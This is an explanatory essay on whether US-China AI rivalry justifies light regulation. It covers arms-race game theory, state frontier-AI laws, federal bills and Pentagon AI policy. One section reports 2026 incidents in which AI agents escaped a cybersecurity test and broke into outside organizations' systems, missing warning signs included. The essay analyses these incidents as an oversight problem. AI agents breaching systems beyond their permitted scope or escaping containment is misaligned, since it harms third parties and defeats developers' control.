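# Should the United States hold back on AI oversight because of China? The positions, arms-race theory and the historical record

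## What the question is and the ideas it needs

The United States and China are rivals in artificial intelligence (AI), and Americans disagree about whether that rivalry is a reason to regulate the industry lightly. President Donald Trump resists measures that might hinder an industry he considers vital to global competition, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). The dispute is mostly about frontier models, which are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the few companies that build them. The simplest argument for light regulation is that China ignores safety rules, rules slow developers down, and the country that leads in AI gains power, so the United States should hold back on rules.

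Those three claims don't yet support the conclusion. Suppose all of them are true, but the American lead (how far ahead the best American models are, in months or in capability) is five years. A rule that costs developers three months would then change very little. Written out in full, the argument has six premises:

1. China does not hold its AI developers to safety rules.
2. China would not adopt such rules, or slow down, because the United States had done so.
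3. Safety rules slow the developers that must obey them.
4. The American lead is short enough for that delay to let China overtake.
5. The country with the most capable AI gains lasting power over its rivals.
6. Falling behind China would be worse than the harms the rules would prevent.

Premise 1 is a factual claim about Chinese law and how officials enforce it, while premise 2 is a prediction about how a rival reacts. Premises 3 and 4 matter only together, because whether a delay is harmless or disastrous depends on the size of the lead. Premise 6 requires a judgement about how likely an AI disaster is, and people who agree on everything else can still disagree about that.

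Someone who accepts that premise 1 is false could still make a weaker version of the argument, in which China has rules but they delay Chinese developers less than American rules would delay American ones.

### Two kinds of restraint

"Restraint" has two meanings in this debate. Restraint in oversight, also called light oversight, means that a government deliberately keeps its rules for AI developers few or voluntary. Restraint in development, usually called pacing, means that a company or country builds more capable AI more slowly than it could, so that safety work can keep up. Many people who favor light oversight do so because they want less pacing.

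In practice, oversight and restraint in development can also occur separately. A law that makes a company publish its safety plan is oversight, but the company can go on training models as fast as before. A company that postpones a risky model when no rule requires it to is showing restraint in development. Firm oversight, meaning binding safety duties on the developers of the most capable models whether or not a rival country imposes them too, therefore need not amount to a slowdown. Premise 3 is about how much of a slowdown it causes.

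Studies of arms control almost always use "restraint" in the second sense, to mean that a state builds fewer weapons than it could. The question is then whether its rival does the same. This evidence applies directly to pacing, but it applies to oversight only to the extent that oversight slows the building of AI.

### The steps of oversight

Oversight ranges from requiring a company to publish a document to ordering it to stop work. Disclosure is the lightest form. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act requires a large developer to publish a framework explaining how it judges whether a model could cause a catastrophe, how it reduces that risk, and how it protects the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft (New York State Senate, *Transparency requirements*, 2026). The developer must also publish a summary of its risk assessments with each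 new model. It meets this requirement if it already includes the summary in its system card, the technical report that developers commonly release alongside a model. Disclosure also includes reporting safety incidents to a regulator.

Testing goes further, because the developer must look for dangerous abilities as well as describe its practices. Much depends on who sets the test. The New York law lets developers choose their own thresholds and contains no pass mark. Senator Mark Warner has proposed giving the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, the lead in testing and verifying models, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

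In an outside audit, someone other than the developer checks whether it followed the rules or whether its safety measures are adequate. The FRONTIER Act, a bill before the House of Representatives, includes both checks, as the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026) explains. One auditor would check each year whether a large developer had complied with the law and with its own framework. A second body would judge whether the safety measures were adequate, but only for developers with revenues above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending over three years. The bill defines adequate as the model's expected benefits outweighing its catastrophic risk. A company that faithfully followed a poor plan could pass the compliance audit and fail the adequacy review.

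Licensing requires a developer to get the government's permission before training or releasing a model. The FRONTIER Act would license the bodies that do the verifying, rather than developers. Senate negotiators have a draft that comes close to licensing. It would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models, as Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

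The most restrictive step is an ordered pause, and proposals differ widely in how much work they would stop. The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend work on a single model that posed an imminent risk of, for instance, fifty deaths or a billion dollars of damage. A provisional order would lapse after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary made a fresh finding. A draft bill from Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, is narrower still. It would require the Commerce Department to ask a federal judge to halt the model, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would pause all advanced AI development until a federal agency exists to protect the public. The two senses of restraint fully overlap only in this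 last bill, which uses oversight to compel pacing.

An argument against one of these steps may not apply to another. Premises 3 and 4 would clearly count against a licence that developers had to wait months for, but they count much less against a summary that an existing system card already contains. An emergency power delays nobody until an official uses it, so its burden depends on how often that happens.

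The White House has nonetheless opposed even the lightest step. A Utah bill of 2026 would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days, and would have let whistleblowers sue. The White House wrote to the state senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to this "unfixable bill", which then died in the senate (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026). To justify that opposition by pointing to China, one would have to show that publishing plans and reporting incidents takes enough time to matter, not just that a pause would be ruinous.

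### Payoff tables, dilemmas and arms races

Premise 2 is about what one country will do given what the other does. Game theorists, who study such choices mathematically, use a payoff table to show this. Suppose the United States and China each choose between racing and caution, which means taking the time to make AI systems safe. Each cell below shows an outcome's value to the United States and then to China, and higher numbers are better.

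| | China is cautious | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **United States is cautious** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **United States races** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If China is cautious, the United States gets 3 from caution and 5 from racing. If China races, the United States gets 0 from caution and 1 from racing. Racing is better for the United States in either case, and since the table is symmetrical, China reasons the same way. Both race and get 1 each, although both would prefer the 3 they would each get if both were cautious.

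A Nash equilibrium is a combination of choices in which no player gains by changing only its own choice. If both countries are cautious, either one gains by switching to racing (its payoff rises from 3 to 5). If only one races, the cautious one gains by switching (from 0 to 1). If both race, a country that switches alone loses (from 1 to 0), so mutual racing is the only equilibrium. A game with this structure is called a prisoner's dilemma.

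Now lower the 5 to 2 and leave everything else alone.

| | China is cautious | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **United States is cautious** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **United States races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

If China races, the United States still does better by racing, getting 1 instead of 0. But if China is cautious, the United States now gets 3 from caution and only 2 from racing. Neither country gains by abandoning mutual caution, so mutual caution is now an equilibrium, as is mutual racing. This game is called a trust dilemma. It is also called a stag hunt, after a story in which two hunters can catch a stag together but only a hare each alone.

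In a trust dilemma, the equilibrium the countries reach depends on what they expect of each other. Let *p* be the probability that the United States assigns to China being cautious. The expected payoff to the United States is 3*p* from caution and 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*, from racing, so caution is better when *p* is above one half. In the prisoner's dilemma, racing has an expected payoff of 5*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + 4*p*, which is higher than 3*p* for any *p*. The surer the United States is that China will hold back, the more it gains by racing instead of being cautious. Verification, meaning ways for one state to check that another is keeping an agreement, can therefore be enough to make caution rational in a trust dilemma, but in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma it must be combined with a penalty for cheating.

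The numbers are invented, but the choice between 5 and 2 reflects a real disagreement about how much a country gains by racing while its rival holds back. Someone who accepts premise 5 and thinks the winner will be able to control what it has built will rate that gain high. Someone who fears loss of control, in which AI systems act against their developers' intentions and nobody can correct or stop them, will rate it lower, because a country that hurries faces that danger even if it wins. Arguments about which game the two countries are playing are therefore largely arguments about premises 5 and 6.

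The tables leave a lot out. They show both governments choosing once, at the same time, whereas real governments choose repeatedly and watch each other in between. They treat each country as a single actor and ignore the companies within it. They also describe restraint in developing AI, so passing an incident-reporting law does not by itself move a government from the racing row to the cautious one.

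States can also race when neither seeks a prize. In a security dilemma, the steps a state takes for its own safety make its rival less safe, and the rival responds in kind. For example, the United States might train a model to find weaknesses in its own networks so that engineers can repair them. The same model could find weaknesses in Chinese networks. Beijing can't observe American intentions, so it might build a similar model, which would alarm Washington. An arms race is a competition in which each state builds up mainly in response to what its rival builds. It can start from a security dilemma or because both sides want to dominate. Reassurance has some chance of working in the first case and very little in the second.

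### American rules in December 2026

Congress has passed no comprehensive AI law, and states have acted in its absence (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). Three states have laws aimed at frontier developers. California passed the first, SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025 (FPF, *California’s SB 53*). Illinois passed the third, which differs from the other two in requiring an annual independent audit, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026).

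| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit duties from 2028 |
| Published safety framework | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Independent audit | No | No | Every year |

All three laws apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and their heavier duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. In New York and Illinois, a first violation can cost a company up to $1 million and later ones up to $3 million. On the scale above, these laws go as far as requiring disclosure and, in Illinois, a compliance audit. None requires a licence or lets a state halt a model.

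Two features of New York's law matter for the China argument. First, under the New York State Senate's *Reporting* (2026), large developers must send the state a summary, normally every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use only internally, so oversight can begin before a product launch. Second, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*, the law covers models developed, deployed or operated in New York, wherever the company has its headquarters. In principle, a large enough Chinese developer that offered its model there would have the same duties as an American one, so the burden would not fall only on American firms.

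The main federal instrument is a voluntary accord that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and the chip maker Nvidia signed with Trump in September 2026. It provides for internal and external auditors to assess safety. Trump called the approach "self-policing", according to AP. The accord resembles the audit step in content, but a company that broke it would face no legal penalty.

It is uncertain whether the state laws will survive. Congress can override state law, a power called pre-emption, but it has not done so for AI. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The administration then tried other ways to limit state laws. An executive order in December 2025 created a Justice Department task force to challenge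 state AI laws in court. In March 2026 the White House sought a "minimally burdensome national standard" in a framework. That July the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, asked for comments on a proposed statement that existing federal rules override some state AI laws where they conflict.

Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) stresses that none of these is a statute. The privacy group EPIC disputes that the president or the commission has the power to erase state AI laws. The pressure may still have had some effect. In May 2026, while lawsuits by xAI and the Justice Department were pending, Colorado replaced its 2024 AI Act with a law that, in EPIC's view, dropped many safety and testing requirements.

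The FRONTIER Act would set by statute how far states can regulate AI developers. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a forerunner in June proposed to pre-empt state laws for three years. The July bill barred states from imposing new duties on developers in disclosure, auditing and incident reporting, and its summary named the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. On 19 November Representative Lori Trahan, the bill's Democratic co-author, published a revised outline that would instead let states demand more than the federal law but not less. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that her Republican partner, Jay Obernolte, had not agreed to the changes by the end of the month. Democrats won both chambers in the November elections and take control in January 2027, but any bill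 they pass will still need Trump's signature or enough Republican votes to override his veto.

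## The case for light oversight

The Trump administration set out its view of AI safety rules three weeks after taking office. In *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris*, Vice President Vance (2025) told governments that the AI future would not be "won by hand-wringing about safety" and that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off". He allowed that some safety concerns would remain but wanted governments to focus on the opportunity. He also warned about "authoritarian regimes" that export cheap technology, though he didn't name China.

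The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (July 2025) makes the rivalry explicit. Its three signatories, including Trump's adviser David Sacks, describe "a race to achieve global dominance" and compare it to the space race. Under the plan, federal agencies look for rules that hinder AI and revise or repeal them, and they may limit AI funding to states whose rules would make the money less effective. The plan leaves room for "prudent" state laws. The administration also wanted government to support safety work without requiring it, and the plan has chapters on research into controlling AI systems and on evaluating them.

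In September 2026, Trump responded to a new essay by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that called for a slowdown. Trump said the only guardrail the country needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT" and added "Whoever wins AI, wins!", as Forlini reported in *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (2026). He has also claimed that stronger regulation could let China eclipse the United States, according to the Associated Press' *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026). Yet he signed the voluntary accord on auditing two weeks later, which suggests he objects more to legal compulsion than to auditors.

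These statements, and writings by others who share the view, contain five separate arguments. The arguments rest on different premises, so rebutting one may not rebut the others.

### A lead in AI compounds

"Whoever wins AI, wins" makes most sense if a small lead turns into a large one. That could happen through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. Rohit Krishnan considers this possibility in Strange Loop Canon's *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China*, an essay replying to the blogger Scott Alexander's argument that safety rules would not make the United States fall behind. In Krishnan's decision tree, if self-improvement happens, the first country to build superintelligence (AI that greatly exceeds human ability in nearly all intellectual work) wins for good. If the race with China is also close, every month matters,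 and the result is "Disaster!" if safety rules meaningfully slow developers.

An example with invented numbers shows why months could matter so much. Suppose AI capability doubles every four months and the United States is eight months ahead. American systems are then four times as capable as Chinese ones, and that ratio holds as long as both countries keep up the pace. Now suppose self-improvement cuts the doubling time to one month in both countries, with China reaching that stage eight months later. The eight-month lead then equals eight doublings, making American systems 256 times as capable. A rule that delayed American developers by three months would reduce that to 32 times.

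This argument depends on premise 5, that the leader gains lasting power. To count against any particular rule, it also needs premises 3 and 4. It applies to measures that can delay training or release, namely licensing, tests that a model must pass, and an ordered pause. It gives little reason to oppose requiring a published safety plan. Krishnan's tree includes branches where rules do no harm, either because they add little overhead or because the American advantage in compute (the computing power used to train and run AI models) is large enough that "6mo slower might be fine".

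In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026) doubt that a lead would last. They point out that when OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, it kept quiet about how it had built the model. The release still showed competitors that the approach worked, and the Chinese company DeepSeek had a comparable model four months later. Developers can also train a model on a rival's outputs, a technique called distillation. Anthropic has accused three Chinese companies of distilling its models through roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Arbel and Tokson accept that leads in stealth aircraft and advanced chipmaking machines have lasted for decades, but they attribute those leads to factories and manufacturing skill, which are harder to copy than an algorithm.

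Their evidence counts for less if self-improvement is fast. A four-month lag is short at today's pace, but if capability doubled every month, it would be a 16-fold gap. They answer that technologies usually show diminishing returns and that shortages of hardware and electricity would slow a self-improving system, but nobody has tested this. Their argument is stronger when they ask how a temporary advantage becomes permanent. In their view, the leader would have to conquer its rival, destroy its capacity for AI research or threaten it with annihilation. Anyone who relies on premise 5 in its strongest form needs to explain which of these the United States would do, or how else it would make its lead last.

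### The leader sets the world's standards

In the Action Plan, the White House predicts that whoever has "the largest AI ecosystem" will set global standards and reap economic and military benefits. This is premise 5, with the lead measured by number of users instead of capability. The prediction could be true even if AI never improves itself and China's best models stay a year behind.

Vance made the political argument in Paris, where he cited subsidized surveillance cameras and 5G equipment and said that buying from authoritarian regimes means "chaining your nation to an authoritarian master". In *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen had similarly argued that Chinese dominance was the greatest AI risk, because China's leadership sees AI as a means of controlling its population and intends to spread that model abroad.

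China is competing for users by promoting cheap open-source models around the world, and some American companies have adopted them, the Associated Press reports. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has responded that the United States needs more open models of its own.

This is therefore mainly an argument against rules on release and use. If a licensing rule delayed an open American model by six months, foreign developers could build on a Chinese one instead. But New York's requirement to report on models that a company uses only internally does not directly drive away foreign customers.

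But adoption also depends on trust. The Action Plan attributes slow adoption by large organizations partly to distrust and to "a lack of clear governance and risk mitigation standards", so some oversight could enlarge the American ecosystem. Krishnan concedes this, remarking that cars with seatbelts beat cars without them. A lead in users may also not last, since Arbel and Tokson observe that customers switch between AI models based on cost and convenience. A national 5G network is much harder to replace than a model, so Vance's comparison fits AI infrastructure better than it fits AI models.

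### Small rules grow into large ones

Fear of where such rules lead, rather than either of these arguments, explains why the White House fought Utah's disclosure bill. In the Action Plan, the White House objects that President Biden's executive order on AI "foreshadowed an onerous regulatory regime", though Arbel and Tokson describe what the order imposed on AI companies as basic safety reporting.

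Krishnan argues that sensible guardrails create a regulatory apparatus that then expands, which he calls the regulatory ratchet. He cites financial regulation after 2008, aviation after the September 2001 attacks, and the Food and Drug Administration. He also thinks that estimates of compliance costs miss most of the friction inside a company. The ratchet argument depends on premise 3, applied to the rules that a law would eventually bring rather than to the law itself. That makes it the most direct of the five arguments against disclosure.

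Two of Krishnan's three examples don't fully support his argument. Governments tightened financial and aviation rules after disasters, and AI safety rules are meant to prevent disasters. If disasters drive most of the growth in regulation, a modest rule that made one less likely might limit that growth. Governments have also cut back AI rules. Trump rescinded Biden's order as soon as he took office, and Colorado replaced its AI Act with a weaker law in 2026, before the original had expanded.

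The ratchet is still a reason to write rules narrowly, which is how Krishnan uses it. In the Strange Loop Canon essay, he says that more transparency, whistleblower protection, and red-teaming (attacking a model to find its flaws) before release can all help. He writes that most current proposals don't yet seem likely to turn the United States into "the Brussels of AI". He objects to vague duties and to many state laws on unrelated subjects, from algorithmic discrimination to deepfakes, each with its own compliance work. A single federal law would address much of his complaint about state laws.

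### Rules protect incumbents

Vance told his Paris audience that those demanding regulation most aggressively were very often companies that already had an advantage in the market. He suggested that when "a massive incumbent" asks for safety rules, governments should consider whether the rules serve the public or the company. His example was the European Union's data protection law, under which small firms face endless compliance costs and some block European users.

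Andreessen made the same accusation with an old economists' phrase, "Baptists and bootleggers". Baptists supported Prohibition because they thought alcohol was wrong, while bootleggers supported it because they profited from selling alcohol illegally. He cast the heads of some AI companies as bootleggers who hoped for a government-approved cartel closed to startups and open-source developers. His firm invests in startups, so he has an interest too.

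The argument depends on a specific version of premise 3, that rules burden small firms more than large ones. On its own, it would be just as good if China had no AI industry. It bears on the rivalry with China only if the American lead depends on newcomers, which is plausible. Arbel and Tokson recall that Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and that OpenAI, then a small lab, used it to overtake them.

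Licences and annual audits are the requirements most likely to shut out newcomers, because much of their cost is the same regardless of company size. The three state laws and the FRONTIER Act partly address this with revenue thresholds, which put the heavier duties on incumbents and spare startups. A critic could reply that legislators may lower the thresholds later, but this repeats the ratchet argument.

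People outside the administration also question Amodei's motives. Brosi Babic, a professor at the University of Hong Kong, told Forlini that Amodei's essay was "self-serving editorializing", timed to protect a shrinking lead over Chinese models. Babic may be right about the motive, but a company can profit from a rule that also prevents a disaster, so the rule has to be judged by its effects.

### A promise by China could not be checked

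The last argument is that the United States can't rely on an agreement with China to slow AI development. Sacks said on Fox News that China has "already rejected" slowing the development of the most advanced AI, and that even if it promised to slow down, nobody could confirm that it had. He contrasted this with Cold War arms control, saying, "In this case, we don't have trust and we can't verify."

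The argument rests on premise 2, that a US slowdown would not lead China to slow down. If the two countries are in a trust dilemma, caution makes sense for either one only if it expects the other to be cautious too, and without verification Sacks has no reason to expect that of China. His conclusion is even stronger if they are in a prisoner's dilemma. Whether inspectors or technical monitoring could verify a slowdown is a separate factual dispute.

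China's future intentions are also hard to read, and even if its government isn't racing to build superintelligence this year, it could start next year. Krishnan warns against taking comfort, as some people in the United States do, in the view that China is interested in applying AI rather than in building superintelligence. He notes that the Chinese Communist Party has moved capital very quickly once it judged something strategic, and DeepSeek's founder has said that he believes in superintelligence.

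These arguments count against pacing, especially a mandatory pause, but they count against disclosure, testing and audit only as far as those slow development. The United States can require its own companies to report incidents without a promise from China, just as it inspects its own aircraft without a treaty. When Sacks warns against handing China "the whole ball game", he is answering people who want both countries to slow down together. Many supporters of state safety laws have asked for much less.

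Domestic rules might make an agreement easier to reach. According to the Associated Press, a social media account linked to Chinese state media wrote before the September summit that substantive talks could begin only after the United States showed that safety rules bind its own companies. One post is weak evidence of Beijing's position, and it may have been a bargaining move. Still, it conflicts with the assumption that American rules could only help China.

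### Building a lead in order to spend it on safety

Some people who are very worried about AI disasters still want the United States to move fast now. They reason that a large lead would give the country time to stop and check its work, which a two-month lead would not. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that the United States could give up part of a healthy lead to get safety right at the most dangerous moment. Amodei's essay similarly supports both keeping advanced chips from China and slowing development, which makes sense if the chip controls lengthen the lead and the slowdown uses it.

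For anyone who takes loss of control seriously, this is a better argument than the five above, because the lead serves as a means to safety. It also counts against firm oversight only for a while, since premise 4 stops being true as the lead grows. Trump says the United States is already "leading China, and all others". If that lead is comfortable, the country could give up some of it now in exchange for firmer oversight.

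But no single company controls the national lead. Suppose American developers are twelve months ahead of China, but the best American company is only one month ahead of its nearest American competitor. If that company does only safety work for three months, it will still be nine months ahead of China but two months behind the competitor. Its managers and investors will notice the loss to the competitor first. Every company has this reason to keep going, so domestic competition can use up the time that the lead over China was supposed to provide. Arbel and Tokson note that the leading labs change places on performance rankings monthly, which suggests that the domestic gaps are small. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has asked the government to help coordinate a slowdown, as one would expect from a company that fears losing ground by stopping alone.

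A binding rule on every American frontier developer would remove much of this problem, because none would lose ground to another by obeying it. The plan to build a lead and then spend it is therefore a plan for light oversight now and firm oversight later. Legislators would have to pass the law or grant the emergency powers in advance, and officials would have to recognize when to use them. Someone who opposes all such laws for fear of the ratchet can't easily rely on this plan.

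The lead might also disappear before anyone uses it. If Arbel and Tokson are right that each American advance shows competitors what to copy, racing ahead lengthens the lead by less than the speed of American progress suggests.

### The military version

When the armed forces use AI, the government is the customer, and the checks on that use are mostly its own internal rules, while state laws like New York's are written for developers. The argument for speed is also simpler for military AI, because a military that gets a weapon late may lose a battle.

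In a January 2026 memo, Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, called military AI a race in which "speed wins" and wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" (Department of War, 2026). Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the aims people intend. Hegseth wants soldiers to have the newest commercial models within 30 days of their public release. He ordered officials to add "any lawful use" terms to AI contracts so that developers' usage policies can't forbid anything the law allows. He also created a "Barrier Removal Board", which meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute.

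The memo's list of "blockers" includes testing and certification. In a speech quoted in Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, Hegseth said that the department now treats such barriers as "operational risks". His comparison of dangers is a military form of premise 6, and he doesn't estimate either danger. How plausible the comparison is depends a lot on what the AI is used for. The same memo covers office software for three million staff and AI agents that assist in "kill chain execution", the sequence from finding a target to striking it. It is reasonable to release office tools early and fix them as complaints come in, because a clerk can correct a badly drafted document. That reasoning doesn't extend to strikes, because the damage can't be undone if a missile hits the wrong building.

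The Pentagon already had a more cautious rule for weapons. The January 2023 version of Directive 3000.09 requires designers of autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a human to approve every strike. The department must test the weapons under realistic conditions, including against an enemy who adapts. Senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons before development begins and again before the armed forces use them, though the deputy secretary can waive the reviews in cases of urgent military need.

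Hegseth's memo doesn't mention the directive. But the board's power to waive non-statutory requirements, as worded, covers the directive, because it is department policy rather than a statute. The memo also requires officials to align all existing AI policy guidance with the new approach. Congress could prevent the board from waiving a check by writing it into law. Committee versions of the fiscal year 2026 defense bill directed the secretary to develop AI governance frameworks and teams to oversee and assess models, according to National Defense University's *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*.

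Critics also dispute Hegseth's claim on military grounds. An unreliable weapon is no advantage, and Arbel and Tokson argue that racing produces "more brittle systems" and pushes commanders to delegate too much to machines. AI adds a special danger because thousands of drones may run the same model. An enemy who learns to fool one drone can fool them all, whereas a mechanical fault usually disables a few units at a time. Armies need realistic testing to find such weaknesses before an enemy does.

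Hegseth has a fair answer to part of this, which is that every weapon is imperfect and soldiers who wait for a flawless one fight with older weapons in the meantime. That justifies skipping a test when the time saved matters more than the failures the test would catch, and officials can judge that only weapon by weapon. A general preference for speed isn't enough to justify skipping tests, especially for a military whose own leaders say it is already ahead.

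## The case for firm oversight whatever China does

Many supporters of firm oversight argue that AI rules benefit the country that adopts them, even if nobody else follows. They are replying to the view, behind most objections to American rules, that the rules are a sacrifice worth making only if China makes it too.

Toner, Xiao and Ding (2023) made an early version of this case in *The Illusion of China's AI Prowess*, published in Foreign Affairs. Sam Altman had just warned the Senate that regulation might slow American industry so much that "China or somebody else makes faster progress". Toner, Xiao and Ding answered that Chinese language models were at least two or three years behind, so Congress could regulate without losing the lead to China. They also recalled the "bomber gap" and "missile gap" of the Cold War, when American officials made policy around Soviet advantages that didn't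 exist.

Their estimate of the US lead is out of date, since DeepSeek took only four months to match OpenAI's first reasoning model. But they also argued that harms from existing AI systems would keep multiplying while Congress waited, and this argument doesn't depend on how far behind China is.

Supporters of firm oversight now give five main reasons why it serves the United States. Several appear in Scott Alexander's 2025 Astral Codex Ten essay *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, which Krishnan was answering. Only one, that American caution encourages Chinese caution, depends on how Beijing reacts.

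### Accidents strike the developer's own country first

This argument assumes that a failing AI system does most of its damage where people build and use it. American companies build and use the most capable systems first, so Americans are the most exposed. They would therefore gain the most from rules that make failures rarer or smaller.

The journalist Robert Wright argued in Nonzero's *Fear not the Chinese bots* (2023) that rivalry with China is also a reason for caution. He wrote that America was making itself the canary in the AI coal mine while China watched the canary's health. In his view, if AI throws American society into chaos while Chinese society stays stable, America has lost. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) adds the risk of deliberate misuse, since without safeguards hostile states can use AI for disinformation and small groups can get its help with biological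 weapons.

The case also assumes that companies won't take enough care on their own. Brundage observes in *AI Policy Considerations for the Trump Administration* that AI companies routinely release products with faults they know about, because competition leaves no time to fix everything. An accident could do billions of dollars of damage, and the law is unclear about who would pay. A company that expects to pay for only part of the damage will take more risk than is good for the country.

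### The break-ins of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) escaped from a cybersecurity test at OpenAI. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents compromised parts of the company's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models and datasets. A research model that OpenAI used only internally was mainly responsible.

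The agents were trying to do well on the test, not to do damage, Fortune (2026) reported. Modal Labs, an American cloud-computing company, also reported access by an OpenAI agent. Hugging Face reported in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that the intruders had reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. It found no evidence of tampering with its public models.

Anthropic disclosed similar break-ins at the end of July. Anadolu Agency (2026) reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* that Anthropic's models had got into three real organizations during misconfigured tests going back to April, and that malicious code from one model had run on 15 systems.

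The existing and proposed rules would have applied to the OpenAI case as follows.

| Rule | In force in July 2026? | Would it have applied? |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reports to the state | In California only | Unclear, because nobody died or was injured |
| Regular summaries of risks from internal models | In California only | Yes, but they depend on the developer's own assessment |
| Yearly compliance audit (Illinois, FRONTIER Act) | No | Yes, to check whether OpenAI had followed its own framework |
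| Review of whether safety measures are adequate (FRONTIER Act) | No | Yes, to judge whether OpenAI's containment was good enough |
| Emergency suspension (FRONTIER Act) | No | Only if officials saw an imminent risk of mass deaths or a billion dollars of damage |

California's SB 53, as signed in 2025, counts a loss of control as a reportable incident only if it kills or injures someone. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to bring out that behavior and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Lawyers could argue either way about whether the July incident was reportable. A reporting deadline would hardly have informed the public sooner, because OpenAI (2026) published its first account on 21 July, five days after Hugging Face's.

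The more serious failure came earlier. CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* reports that the behavior emerged in OpenAI's research environment more than two months before the breach. OpenAI missed several warning signs and failed to act on others, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). A regulator can't learn about something the company has overlooked from a summary of the company's own risk assessments.

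An outside auditor might have noticed the warnings that OpenAI missed, if free to choose where to look. After the breach, OpenAI asked two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to analyze only what happened between 7 and 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That period excludes the weeks in which OpenAI missed the warnings. An auditor required by law wouldn't need the company's invitation, but one who came once a year could still miss a problem that grew in two months. The case therefore supports audits with wide access more than it supports the disclosure duties in most state laws.

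The incident only partly supports the claim that accidents harm the developer's own country first. OpenAI, Hugging Face and Modal Labs are all American, as the argument predicts. But developers all over the world use Hugging Face, and a Chinese company's agents, taking the same test, might have broken into the same systems. The victims may have been American because so many useful targets are in the United States, not because the developer is American. In that case, American rules would still prevent accidents caused by American developers, but Americans would remain exposed to accidents caused by foreign ones.

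### Security rules protect the lead

Anyone who values the American lead should want to stop China from stealing American models. Copying a model's weights gives a thief its abilities without paying to train it. If companies guard their weights less well than the national interest requires, rules that make them improve their security help the United States stay ahead.

In the Astral Codex Ten essay, Alexander points out that a data center secure enough to contain a hostile AI also keeps out Chinese spies. He calls SB 53 the strictest existing AI cybersecurity law because it requires developers to report how they protect unreleased model weights. Safety advocates also want tags on advanced chips that let governments track them, which would make smuggling to China harder.

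Suppose the United States leads China by eight months and there is a 30% chance that a theft will wipe out that lead. The expected lead is then 0.7 × 8, or 5.6 months. A security rule that delays American developers by one month but cuts the chance of theft to 10% raises the expected lead to 0.9 × 7, or 6.3 months. These invented numbers illustrate how a rule can slow American developers and still increase the country's expected lead.

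Congress already treats theft as a real danger. In April 2026 a House committee held a hearing titled "China's Campaign to Steal America's AI Edge", where Chan, who wrote *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* (2026), testified. The July break-in should also worry anyone who trusts companies to protect themselves. If OpenAI's test agents could compromise its research infrastructure, a foreign intelligence service might be able to as well.

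But SB 53 makes a company describe its security without setting a standard for it, so a company with weak security can comply by describing it honestly. Guarding the weights also does not prevent distillation, and it is irrelevant to models whose weights the developer publishes.

### Trusted systems spread faster

Oversight can speed up adoption if buyers avoid AI they can't assess and if binding rules give them assurances they believe. The White House partly accepts this in its Action Plan. *America First Meets Safety First* (Brundage and Werner, 2025) argues that clear American leadership on safety and security could also make American products more attractive abroad.

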